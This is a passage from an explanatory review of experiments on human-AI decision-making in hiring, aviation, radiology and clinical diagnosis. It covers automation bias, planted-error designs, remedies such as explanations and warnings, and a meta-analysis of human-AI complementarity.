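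To test this, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to screen 44 job applications each for a software engineering post. He wrote the applications using an international survey of adults that included a maths test, and told the recruiters to judge maths ability alone. One group had no AI, and the other three had an AI that was right about 75% of the time, about 85% of the time, or always. The algorithms came from a programming experiment published in 2020, before LLM chatbots were common. Recruiters knew their AI's accuracy and practised with it on eight applications before the 32 that counted.

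The table gives the share of right decisions, as Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, calculated it from Dell'Acqua's regression results.

| Group | Recruiters | AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 72.3% | – |
| Weaker AI | 75.4% | 75% |
| Better AI | 74.4% | 85% |

The one-point advantage of the weaker AI could easily be due to chance. The difference was significant only on a second measure, which also rewarded confidence in right answers and penalized confidence in wrong ones. The evidence on effort is stronger, since recruiters with the weaker AI spent much longer on each application. Collins quotes a retelling of the study from Ethan Mollick's book *Co-Intelligence*, in which recruiters with the better AI decided worse than those with no AI, but Dell'Acqua found that both imperfect AIs helped on average.

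The figures for AI alone suggest that wrong overrides hurt these recruiters more than inattention did. Recruiters with the better AI would have been right 85% of the time if they had simply accepted every recommendation. They scored about 11 points lower, so for every 100 applications they must have overridden the AI wrongly about 11 more times than rightly. The model predicts harm from low effort because it assumes that checking reveals the truth, but these recruiters were right only 72% of the time by themselves. Inattention would be more dangerous in a job where careful people can catch most of the AI's errors.

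Collins also points out that the instructions said the better AI had performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, and that the weaker one had performed "well" and made "some". Recruiters may have reacted to this wording instead of the AI's accuracy. He would like a replication that varies the two separately, but none seems to have appeared.

### An AI that interviews applicants

Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, studied real hiring and measured later employment as the outcome. They worked with a recruitment firm filling entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines, and randomly assigned 67,056 applications to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. Applicants then took a language and reasoning test, and human recruiters made every hiring decision.

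| Share of all applicants who | Human interviewer (13,557) | AI interviewer (40,103) |
|---|---|---|
| Received an offer | 8.70% | 9.73% |
| Started the job | 5.63% | 6.62% |
| Were still employed a month later | 4.62% | 5.42% |

For every 1,000 applicants, AI interviews led to about ten more offers than human interviews, and eight more people in work a month later. In the AI group, 56% of offers led to at least a month's employment, compared with 53% in the human group. These counts give no sign that recruiters simply lowered their standards, which should have made the AI group's share smaller. In the abstract of a 2026 version, Jabarian and Henkel also report no decline in the productivity of the people hired.

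Among everyone who accepted an offer, people interviewed by AI were 6% more likely to start work and stay for 30 days than those interviewed by humans. The gain came from more people starting work, since about 82% of those who started stayed for a month in both groups. Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* incorrectly applies the 6% figure to only those who started.

The AI in this experiment changed the evidence on which the recruiter decided, but it did not give advice. It recommended nobody, so the recruiter had no AI answer to accept or reject, and over-reliance and complementarity do not apply. The AI's interviews covered a median of nine topics, compared with five when humans asked the questions. Human recruiters more often ended an interview early because the applicant failed some requirement. Of the AI's interviews, 5% ended because the applicant refused to talk to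 a machine, and 7% had technical problems.

The design also changed who judged the interview. Recruiters judged the interviews they conducted, but AI interviews went to a recruiter who had not taken part and who worked from the recording and transcript. Recruiters gave AI-interviewed applicants higher interview scores and relied more on those applicants' language tests. These differences might come from better questions, or from having someone other than the interviewer make the decision. A fourth group, in which one recruiter interviewed and another decided, would have separated the two explanations.

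*From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) notes that the results come from one provider, one labour market and one type of job. Jabarian took an unpaid advisory post at the firm after the study ended.

*Better Together* (2025) comes closer to testing advice. An AI interviewed 1,108 applicants for four real jobs and wrote a report on each. The researchers then kept the applicants the same and varied only what recruiters saw. One group of recruiters got the AI's report as well as the résumé and its score. Keeping the applicants the same matters because only about a quarter of those invited completed the 30–40 minute interview. Adding such an interview to a normal hiring process may leave more motivated applicants, who might do better even if recruiters never opened the reports.

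### Fairness as a separate outcome

Advice can make decisions more accurate but less fair. Suppose two groups each include 100 qualified applicants, and a recruiter without AI picks out 60 from each. With AI, she picks out 85 from the first group and 65 from the second. She now finds more qualified applicants in both groups, but those in the second group are much less likely to be picked than those in the first. Advice can also make decisions fairer but less accurate. If she picks out 70 and 50 without AI and 58 from each group with it, the gap closes, but she finds four fewer qualified people overall.

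Researchers also have to decide which gap between groups to measure. If 40% of one group and 20% of another are qualified, even a perfect recruiter will select the groups at different rates, so unequal selection rates don't prove bias. Equal rates would require rejecting qualified candidates or selecting unqualified ones.

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, avoided this problem by making the main candidates equally qualified. Their 528 participants completed 1,526 screening tasks for 16 occupations. Each task had five candidates, including two white men and two men who were Asian, Black or Hispanic. No single choice between equally qualified candidates is wrong, but over many tasks, fair participants should choose both groups equally often. Participants did so with no AI or with an unbiased one. When a simulated AI favoured one group, they chose that group's candidates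 up to 90% of the time.

HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* quotes Kyra Wilson, who led the study, as saying that people accepted the AI's biases unless those biases were obvious. In some conditions, even participants who considered the AI's recommendations poor or unimportant followed its bias. Wilson and colleagues also had some participants first take an implicit association test, a timed sorting task meant to reveal unconscious stereotypes. Taking the test made them 13% more likely to choose candidates who did not fit common stereotypes about race and job status.

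In Brookings' *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions*, the researchers argue that rules requiring a human in the loop are therefore not enough. The experiment partly supports this, since human review did little to remove a bias that reviewers could not easily see. But the headline of TechRepublic's *Recruiters Follow AI's Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says* overstates the result, because 90% is a maximum and the study describes its participants only as people, not as recruiters. The candidates were also equally qualified, so participants had little reason to reject a recommendation. A recruiter might resist more if the AI passed over a clearly better candidate. Because the researchers chose how biased the AI was, the experiment cannot show how much bias a real hiring tool would introduce.

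AI may also reduce unfairness that comes from human judgement. *A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026) found several cognitive biases in recruiters' assessments of recorded interviews that were absent from the AI's assessments. In the Philippine experiment, 3.3% of surveyed applicants reported gender discrimination after an AI interview, compared with 6.0% after a human one. However, only 14% of the applicants who received the survey completed it. It also measured how applicants felt they were treated, and they cannot see some forms of discrimination, such as a recruiter giving the job to a less qualified man.

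Averages can hide unfairness within a group. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* describes Galdón-Clavell's audit of a partly automated public employment service. The audit covered about 497,000 records of candidates and vacancies from 2017 to 2022. Overall results looked equal, but the audit found gaps by salary, by age and for people in more than one disadvantaged group. For example, a tool could select men and women at the same rate while rejecting most older women, if it selected enough younger ones. Detecting such a gap in a trial takes many more applicants than detecting a change in average accuracy.

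## Experiments with deliberately wrong advice

Even a good AI adviser is sometimes wrong, and anyone who installs one will want to know how often its users catch the mistakes. Ordinary trials measure this poorly because they include few cases that the AI gets wrong. Suppose doctors make 200 diagnoses with AI and 200 without, and the AI is wrong in 10% of cases. Each group then has only 20 such cases. If wrong advice lowers accuracy on them from 50% to 30%, the trial's estimate of this 20-point loss has a margin of error of about 30 points. Averaged over all cases, the loss is only two points, so a small benefit on the other cases can easily hide it.

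Cusacovich and colleagues could not tell whether seeing their consultation assistant's mistakes led doctors to repeat them. The estimated odds of giving the AI's wrong answer were about twice as high when doctors could see it, but the interval ran from 0.9 to 5.2 times, which includes no difference.

Researchers can get round the problem with a *planted error*, wrong advice that they insert on purpose without telling participants where. If half the advice in the example is wrong, the margin of error falls from 30 points to about 13. Researchers can measure the harm wrong advice does by comparing it with no advice. Using right advice as the comparison gives a larger number, because it adds the benefit that people would have got from the right advice.

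### From flight simulators to mammograms

The best-known early experiments come from aviation. The psychologist Linda Skitka and her colleagues published a simulator study in 1999, which Skitka describes in detail in *Automation*, a report to NASA. Eighty students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target. They also watched a map and a set of gauges, and pressed buttons when certain events occurred. Half had a computer aid that announced the events and told them what to press. These students knew that the map and gauges were always right but that the aid could be wrong. Of 100 events, the aid announced 88 correctly, missed six and gave a wrong instruction on six.

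| What the aid did | Events | Right responses with the aid | Right responses without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the right instruction | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Gave no instruction | 6 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Gave a wrong instruction | 6 | 2.1 | about 6 |
| Total | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The last figure for wrong instructions was calculated by subtraction. The aid improved the total by five events, so it would have passed the augmentation test in an ordinary trial. But students with the aid missed 41% of the events it did not announce, compared with 3% for students without it, and they followed 65% of its wrong instructions.

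Too much trust in the aid does not seem to explain this, since students on average thought it was about 82% reliable when the true figure was 94%. In a later experiment, Skitka gave 70 students written scenarios in which a computer and the gauges disagreed about which engine had failed, and told them how reliable each source was. Students mostly chose the more reliable source and showed no overall preference for the computer. Skitka concludes that people in the simulator had failed to look at the gauges, rather than looked at them and disbelieved them.

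Professionals made similar mistakes. *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (Aviation Today, 2000) reports that nearly all the pilots in one simulation shut down an engine after a false fire message, although they said afterwards that such a message was not enough to diagnose a fire.

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) used the design with 27 radiologists. The radiologists rated mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks, with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. The researchers made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

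| Radiologists | Right ratings when the suggestion was right | Right ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Radiologists at all levels of experience performed about equally well when the suggestion was right, but more experienced radiologists did somewhat better when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists were also the most likely to follow suggestions that overstated how suspicious an image was.

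The 60-point gap for inexperienced radiologists includes any benefit from right advice as well as any harm from wrong advice. Diagnostic Imaging's *New Study AI Bias and Mammography Assessment* notes that the researchers did not compare these readings with readings without AI. If inexperienced radiologists would have rated half the images correctly without AI, right advice raised their accuracy by 30 points and wrong advice lowered it by 30. If they would have rated 70% correctly, right advice raised it by only 10 points and wrong advice lowered it by 50.

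Some of the effect of wrong AI advice may occur whether or not people believe the advice comes from an AI. *Augmentation or erosion?* cites an experiment in which doctors received the same wrong advice from either a supposed AI or a supposed human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy by similar amounts in both cases.

### Trained doctors and an altered chatbot

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial in which Qazi and colleagues planted errors in an LLM's advice. The participants were 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on LLMs, which included how to evaluate LLM output critically. In the summer of 2025, each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes, and could use conventional resources and consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half the doctors got the recommendations unaltered, and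 the other half got versions with serious errors inserted for three of the six vignettes.

| Measure | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| First-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

The smallest difference the researchers expected to detect in the reasoning score was 8 points, according to the trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), and the effect was well above that. The score gives credit for listing findings for and against each diagnosis, much like the scheme Goh and colleagues used, but the doctors' first-choice diagnoses also got worse.

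These figures are averages over all six cases, but both groups saw the same advice in three of them. If the whole difference came from the other three, wrong advice lowered the reasoning score in those cases by about 28 points and the accuracy of the first choice by about 37. That assumption may not hold, because doctors who noticed one error may have grown suspicious of good advice too. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants consulted the chatbot, so the loss among those who did was probably larger.

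The 28 points again combine harm with lost benefit, since no group worked without the chatbot. An earlier trial by the same researchers, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, gives a rough idea of the benefit. Among its 58 trained doctors, those with unaltered LLM advice scored 27.5 points higher than those with conventional resources. If correct advice helped as much in the later trial, doctors who received a wrong recommendation did about as well as they would have done without the chatbot. This comparison is crude because the doctors and probably the cases differed. But it means the later trial is good evidence that trained doctors miss an LLM's errors, and much weaker evidence that they would be better off without the LLM.

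Doctors in the earlier trial also scored 11.5 points below the LLM alone, so even after training they evidently did not accept all the good advice either.

### Putting in the real error rate

Researchers choose how often a planted-error experiment gives wrong advice, and they choose a high rate so that they can measure its effect. The average result therefore depends on their choice. If right advice adds *g* points to accuracy, wrong advice costs *l* points, and a share *e* of the advice is wrong, then

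net effect = (1 − *e*) × *g* − *e* × *l*.

Suppose right advice raises scores by 10 points and wrong advice lowers them by 20. When 10% of the advice is wrong, the net effect is 9 − 2 = +7 points. When a third is wrong, it is zero, and when half is wrong, as in the trial by Qazi and colleagues, it is −5. Two studies of the same people using the same kind of advice could therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether AI assistance helps.

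The break-even error rate is *g*/(*g* + *l*), where *g* is the gain from correct advice and *l* is the loss from wrong advice. It varies widely between studies. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* reports the gain and the loss separately for people reading X-rays, some of them students.

| Setting | Gain from right advice | Loss from wrong advice | Break-even error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
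| The example | 10 | 20 | 33% |
| Skitka's simulator | 12.7 | 51.6 | 20% |
| X-rays, all participants | 13.4 | 4.8 | 74% |
| X-rays, students | 13.0 | 9.6 | 58% |

The X-ray figures compare answers before and after the advice, so they may include some benefit from a second look. The simulator calculation counts events the aid missed as wrong advice. The aid failed on 12% of events, below the break-even rate of 20%, so it helped overall.

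The break-even rate is unknown for both the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues and the trial of altered ChatGPT advice. Each estimates only the sum *g* + *l*, and the rate depends on how much of that sum is *g*. If the sum is 28 points, the break-even rate is 36% when *g* is 10 points and 71% when *g* is 20.

A hospital that knows its own software's error rate can use it in the formula, but the answer will still be approximate. People who see an error in every second case probably become more careful, while people who have seen a hundred right answers in a row may stop checking, so each error could do more harm in practice than in the experiment. An afternoon's experiment also can't show whether people lose skill over months of use. Finally, the formula gives all mistakes equal weight. If the mistakes that wrong advice causes are three times as harmful as those that right advice prevents,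 the 20-point loss counts as 60, and the break-even rate falls from 33% to 14%.

### Do planted errors resemble real ones?

An AI's real errors tend to occur in cases that are difficult for people too. Doctors in the trial by Cusacovich and colleagues often made the same mistake as the assistant even in consultations where they could not see its suggestion. Wrong advice can't reduce accuracy in cases that doctors would have got wrong without it. Researchers who plant errors in cases that doctors would get right 90% of the time may therefore measure a drop in accuracy of 50 or 60 percentage points, while the drop cannot exceed 40 points if the AI's real errors fall on cases that doctors get right only 40% of the time.

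Other differences could make real errors more dangerous than planted ones. An LLM that misdiagnoses a case usually gives an argument that supports its diagnosis, while a wrong diagnosis substituted by researchers may fit the findings badly and be easier to spot.

Researchers can avoid inventing errors by selecting cases that a real AI got wrong. In *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), ten British breast-screening readers interpreted 60 mammograms, first without AI and six weeks later with a commercial AI product. The AI had missed the cancer in 14 of the cases and raised a false alarm in another 14. In the cases with missed cancers, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. In the false-alarm cases, their specificity (the share of healthy women they correctly cleared) rose from 21% to 39%.

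The first result looks like automation bias, but the second does not, because the readers moved away from the AI's wrong advice. Both results would also occur if readers had become more reluctant to recall women in the second round. The AI's scores may also have reassured them. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows one healthy woman's mammogram on which the AI marked two areas at 35% suspicion and one at 10%. Six of the ten readers marked a false area without AI, and only two did with it.

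Eye-tracking somewhat supports the idea that readers searched less. On cancers the AI had missed, they fixed their gaze 0.44 times per second with AI and 0.47 times without. The difference is small, and all readers had already seen the images once before using AI. The AI's errors were real, but it was wrong in 28 of 60 cases, so these results also need to be tested at a realistic error rate before anyone applies them to a screening programme.

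### What a remedy has to do

An intervention that makes people reject more wrong advice may simply make them reject more advice of any kind. Suppose a warning halves the influence of all advice, so that in the example right advice adds 5 points instead of 10 and wrong advice subtracts 10 instead of 20. In an experiment where half the advice is wrong, the warning appears to help, because the net effect improves from −5 to −2.5. In a hospital where 10% of the advice is wrong, the net benefit falls from +7 to +3.5, because the warning has replaced over-reliance with under-reliance. To avoid reducing the net benefit at that error rate, a warning must reduce the harm from wrong advice by at least nine points for every point it takes away from the benefit of right advice.

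### Explanations

An explanation might let people check the AI's answer, or it might just make the answer more persuasive. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 published cases with scans. A control group had no LLM. The others saw GPT-4's answers, including the errors it made naturally, in one of three formats: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses with a short justification for each, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning (a *chain of thought*).

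| Format | AI alone | Radiologists' gain over control, in points | Matched the AI when it was right | Matched the AI when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 75% | 5.0 (−1.8 to 11.8) | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| List of five (first item) | 65% | 2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) | 91–94% | 30% |

The ranges cover both correct and incorrect explanations. Step-by-step reasoning clearly produced the best results, which Spitzer and colleagues attribute to radiologists being better able to judge whether the advice was correct. The figures support this when the reasoning is compared with the list, but not when it is compared with the diagnosis alone. Radiologists who saw the reasoning matched wrong advice about as often as those who saw only a diagnosis. They did better mainly because they accepted correct advice more often, so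 the reasoning seems to have reduced under-reliance but not over-reliance.

The AI was also more accurate when it reasoned step by step, so the group shown its reasoning had better advice to follow. Spitzer and colleagues found that this group still had an advantage after a statistical adjustment for the AI's accuracy. But the advantage was no longer significant when they kept only the cases where all three formats were right or all three were wrong. In those cases, the reasoning group scored 94.0%, the list group 95.8% and the diagnosis-only group 89.6%. This check leaves out the cases where the format changed whether the AI was right, which are also the cases where the format could matter most.

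The list's poor result is based on only seven cases in which its first diagnosis was wrong. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diagnoses feels complete, so doctors stop thinking of others. In three of those seven cases, though, the right diagnosis was further down the list, where radiologists could have found it.

Other experiments give little reason to expect explanations to help people catch an AI's errors. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, doctors saw an LLM's answer and later its chain of thought, and the chain of thought did not reduce the damage from biased answers. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports an experiment in which Jabbour and colleagues showed clinicians predictions from an AI that made systematic errors. Clinicians were right 61.7% of the time with the predictions alone and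 63.9% of the time when they also saw explanations, a difference that could be due to chance.

The difficulty of checking an explanation may account for much of this. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem. A doctor can quickly look at a spot that software has marked on an image, but she may have to redo most of the diagnosis to check a page of reasoning about a rare disease.

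### Confidence displays and warnings

Dratsch suggests showing users the probability of each output, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Accuracy*. An overall accuracy figure can help people better judge how often to follow the AI, which reduces what Guo and colleagues call reliance loss. Only a confidence level for each case can reduce discrimination loss, by helping people identify which advice to doubt, and this works only if the AI is less confident when it is wrong.

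Qazi and colleagues designed a nudge for a 2026 trial of 72 physicians and six vignettes, combining the model's baseline accuracy with colour-coded confidence signals. A wrong answer could carry a high-confidence colour, which would give doctors an extra reason to accept it. For a hospital, the useful results from this kind of trial are the separate changes on cases with wrong advice and cases with right advice.

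*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) tests three changes to an LLM's advice. About 400 online workers answered law school admission questions and estimated the number of objects in photographs, first alone and then again after reading advice that was good half the time and bad half the time. One version of the advice ended with a reminder to verify it. Another highlighted in red the words for which the model's uncertainty was highest. A third left out the final answer, so that people had to work it out from the argument.

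On the law questions, accuracy rose from 36% to 46% with advice, and it would have reached 62% if people had always chosen correctly between their own answer and the advice whenever one of them was right. None of the three changes significantly changed accuracy. On these questions, the reminder did improve the ratio of how often people followed right advice to how often they followed wrong advice. On the photographs, the reminder and the missing answer both made people move less towards the advice in general, as you would expect if a remedy mostly lowers reliance. The researchers warn that people may learn to ignore a fixed reminder.

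Warnings may also make people less likely to adopt an AI's bias. In the three experiments in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, people classified images of tissue with an AI that made one kind of error, either false alarms or misses, and then classified more images alone. A warning that the AI could be wrong made them take on less of its bias.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

A *cognitive forcing function* makes people think before they can accept advice, for example by asking for their own answer first. This fits Skitka's finding that people fail to look at the evidence, because answering first requires them to look. *AI Watchdog* describes such measures as more reliable than explanations at reducing automation bias in one-off decisions. But three of them failed in an experiment where 373 people judged the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, particularly among participants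 who do not enjoy effortful thinking. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), the measures that reduce over-reliance most also tend to frustrate people most. Busy staff might therefore look for ways around them.

Answering first can also make good advice less useful, because a doctor who has committed to a diagnosis may defend it. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which suggestions improved accuracy if doctors saw them before forming a hypothesis but had minimal benefit afterwards. The doctors tested by Bentegeac and colleagues answered first, and under-reliance was clearly a larger problem for them than over-reliance. Requiring such doctors to answer first would guard against over-reliance but might worsen under-reliance. The requirement makes more sense when the adviser is weak than when it is right much more often than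 its users.

### Training

Skitka tested training directly, with 144 students working alone or in pairs. Students with ordinary instructions followed an average of 3.84 of six wrong prompts. Those who learned about automation bias and the two kinds of error it causes followed 2.59. Telling students they must verify every prompt had no significant effect, and neither did showing the word "Verify" with each prompt or adding a second crew member. No measure reduced the number of events students missed when the aid was silent, which averaged 1.85 out of six. In those cases even a trained person has no prompt to check and must notice the problem herself.

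There is much less evidence on training for doctors who use LLMs. Everyone in the trial of altered ChatGPT advice had taken the 20-hour course, which did not prevent the errors from doing damage, though the damage might have been greater without it. To test this, researchers would have to randomly assign doctors to take the course or not, then give both groups a mixture of right and wrong advice. They would also need a group without AI, because a course could reduce over-reliance just by teaching doctors to distrust everything the chatbot wrote.

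## What pooled experiments show

Whether AI advice helps, and by how much, varies from one experiment to another. A *meta-analysis* pools many experiments to estimate the average effect and to find when it is larger or smaller. Vaccaro and colleagues pooled experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that measured the performance of humans alone, AI alone and humans with AI. Their search found 5,126 papers, of which 74 qualified. These papers reported 106 experiments, which produced 370 results because many experiments tested several kinds of advice or scored people in several ways.

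### A common scale

One experiment may report the percentage of images people classified correctly, and another their average error in guessing house prices. To combine such results, Vaccaro and colleagues converted each one to *Hedges' g*, which divides the difference between two average scores by how much individual scores vary:

*g* = *J* × (average score with AI − average score in the comparison group) / *s*

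Here *s* is the standard deviation of individual scores, and *J* corrects for the tendency of small samples to exaggerate differences. With ten people in each group *J* is about 0.96, and with 50 it is about 0.99. If people average 70% alone and 76% with AI, and the standard deviation is 10 points, *g* is about 0.6. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

The size of *g* also depends on how much people's scores vary. The same six-point gain gives a *g* of about 1.2 when scores have a standard deviation of only 5 points. A hospital therefore can't convert a pooled *g* into a number of extra correct diagnoses unless it knows how much its own doctors' scores vary.

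### The headline results

| Human with AI compared with | Average *g* | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| The human alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| The AI alone | +0.30 | −0.03 to 0.62 |
| Whichever of the two did better | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |

If scores follow a bell curve, +0.64 means that about 74% of people with AI would outscore the average person without it.

People with AI can do better on average than people alone, and perhaps better than the AI alone, yet worse than the better of the two, because which one is better changes from one experiment to the next. An organisation that always used the AI alone would do very badly on the tasks where people are much better. The figure of −0.23 compares people with AI to an organisation that knows, for every task, whether to use a person or the AI.

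### Who was better alone

The results depended heavily on whether the human or the AI was better alone.

| Better alone | Results | *g* against the human alone | *g* against the better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI | 249 | +0.74 | −0.54 |
| The human | 121 | +0.40 | +0.46 |

In the bottom row, the human is better than the AI, so both figures estimate the same thing and differ only because of the statistical model. Advice helped people in both situations, but they had a higher score to beat when the AI was better.

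The paired experiments on hotel reviews and birds fit this pattern. People and AI together outperformed both people alone and the AI alone only on the birds, which people classified better than the AI did. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves.

That may be true, but the same pattern can appear when people are equally good at choosing in both situations. Suppose people always accept half of the advice that would correct them and a tenth of the advice that would mislead them. In one set of 100 cases, only the AI is right in 20 and only the human is right in ten. The advice corrects ten answers and spoils one, so people gain nine correct answers but still score one below the AI. In another set of 100, only the AI is right in ten and only the human is right in 20. The advice corrects five answers and spoils two,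 so people score three above their unaided score, which was already higher than the AI's.

Results also differed significantly, in the statistical sense, between decisions and tasks such as writing, where people create something. The average *g* against the better of the human or the AI alone was −0.27 for decisions and +0.19 for creative tasks, though the second figure rests on only 34 results and could be due to chance. Among decisions, the average was −0.81 when people estimated a number, −0.53 when they chose between two options and +0.11 when they chose among several categories.

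### How far the averages carry

Vaccaro and colleagues estimate that 97.7% of the variation in the complementarity results comes from sources other than sampling error, such as differences between tasks, people and systems. Given the spread they report, the true effect in a new experiment could plausibly lie anywhere from about −2.4 to +1.9. In 140 (44%) of the 315 results on decision accuracy, the human with AI did better than both the human alone and the AI alone. The average effect of −0.23 is therefore a poor guide to what will happen in any particular hospital or court.

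The overall average also includes experiments with older kinds of AI. Experiments with simple statistical models averaged −0.59, while those with deep learning, the approach behind most current AI, averaged −0.02. The average rose from −0.56 for experiments published in 2020 to +0.11 for those published in the first half of 2023. These comparisons can't show that better AI caused the improvement, because the later experiments may also have used different tasks or more skilled people.

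Crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online, supplied 164 of the 370 results. Researchers chose the tasks, and they may prefer ones with clear answers that an AI can attempt alone. Each experiment had to measure people alone, AI alone and the two together, which excludes work that neither could do without the other.

*Publication bias*, journals' preference for positive results, might inflate the gain over the human alone, since smaller experiments reported larger gains. Vaccaro and colleagues found no such pattern in the comparison with the better of the human or the AI alone. Publication bias would not explain the loss they found there, because it would tend to hide a loss.

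A referee argued in Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information* that hospitals and courts keep people involved mainly to prevent rare, serious errors, which average performance doesn't capture. Suppose an AI alone makes five errors in 1,000 cases, one of them fatal, while a doctor with AI makes eight minor ones. Most patients would prefer the doctor, despite the lower score. In the published paper, Vaccaro and colleagues suggest measures that weight errors by how much harm they do, but few experiments include enough cases to count errors this rare.

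### Choosing the baseline after seeing the scores

The comparison with "whichever did better" is also statistically biased against the person with AI. An experiment only estimates how accurate the human and the AI are, and the higher estimate is more likely to be too high by chance. Suppose both are truly right 75% of the time, and each estimate has a standard error (the typical size of a chance error) of four points. The higher estimate will average 77.3%. A person with AI who is truly right 76% of the time is more accurate than either alone, but will on average appear 1.3 points less accurate than whichever did better.

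The bias is largest when the two parties are about equally good. If the AI truly leads by ten points, luck rarely changes which party comes out ahead, and the bias falls below 0.1 points.

Vaccaro and colleagues compared each human-AI combination with whichever of the two had the better observed average alone, so their −0.23 is probably somewhat too low. Given the sampling error typical of their data, this bias would be roughly 0.07 even if the human and the AI were equally good in every experiment, which is less than a third of the loss. This estimate allows for chance differences between participants but not between test cases, and some experiments used as few as 15 images.

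Researchers can avoid the bias by using half of the cases to decide whether the human or the AI does better alone, and the other half to compare the human-AI combination with the better one. They can also compare the combination with the human and the AI separately, and claim complementarity only if it clearly beats both.

### Gains for a group and gains for a person

Even without this bias, an average doesn't show who gains. Suppose an AI scores 80, half the people score 70 alone, and the other half score 90. If the weaker half copy the AI and the stronger half ignore it, the average with AI is 85, which is higher than both the AI's score and the unaided human average of 80. This is *population-level complementarity*. But there is no *individual-level complementarity*, because nobody scores higher than both the AI and their own unaided score.

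*AI Agents for Inventory Control* tests for both. In a classroom experiment, 69 participants managed stock for up to three products in a game, with a different kind of support for each product. For one, they saw a conventional algorithm's recommended order. For another, they saw an LLM's recommendation and its reasoning, which took the algorithm's answer into account. The 10% gain mentioned earlier comes from comparing these two kinds of support and the LLM alone. The "human alone" therefore already had an algorithm's help, so the experiment shows what an LLM adds to an existing tool.

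Nobody managed the same product both with and without the LLM, so the researchers couldn't observe any one person's gain. They could still prove a minimum for the share of people who gained. Let *a* be the higher of a person's own score and the AI's, and *b* the person's score with the AI. Then, for any score *t*,

share who gain ≥ (share with *a* at or below *t*) − (share with *b* at or below *t*).

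For example, if 70% of people have an *a* of 0.5 or less without the AI, but only 20% do with it, at least 50% must have gained. The researchers used the cutoff *t* that gives the largest minimum.

| Product | Average individual gain (95% interval) | Minimum share who gained |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.048 (0.004 to 0.091) | 60.5% |
| 2 | −0.012 (−0.037 to 0.009) | 30.2% |
| 3 | 0.022 (−0.034 to 0.074) | 35.9% |

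The average individual gain across the three products is about 0.019, compared with a population-level gain of 0.050. The gain shrinks by more than half when each person is compared with the better of their own score and the AI's. Some of that drop may again come from the baseline bias, because a single game is a noisy measure of a person's skill.

The minimum shares are also less certain than they look. Picking the largest gap between two distributions favours gaps that arose by chance. With only about 21 people in each group, two groups with identical abilities could easily show a gap of 15 or 20 points. The evidence that many individuals gained is good for the first product but weak for the other two.

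### Explanations

Vaccaro and colleagues found no detectable benefit from explaining the AI's answer or showing its confidence. The average *g* for humans working with AI, measured against the better of the human or the AI alone, was −0.25 with explanations and −0.21 without. It was −0.12 with confidence displays and −0.29 without. But these comparisons are mostly between different experiments, which also differed in tasks and participants.

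*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) provides a better test by pooling comparisons made within the same experiment. The analysis covers 33 studies in which people classified things and each person worked with only one kind of support. People who saw AI advice with an explanation did much better than people with no help (*g* = 0.52), but only slightly better than people who saw the advice without an explanation (*g* = 0.09, interval 0.01 to 0.16). If people's scores have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the explanation adds less than one percentage point.

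Even this small benefit may be an overestimate. It was 0.05 in studies with a low risk of bias and 0.28 in those with a high risk. A study could be rated high-risk if, for example, the researchers did not explain how they assigned people to groups. Without the high-risk studies, the average falls to 0.07, and the interval includes zero. Haag also found no significant difference between explanations that show which features influenced the AI, those that show similar examples and those that describe what would have changed its answer.

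An average near zero can also hide gains on right advice and losses on wrong advice, as in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*

### Feedback and learning

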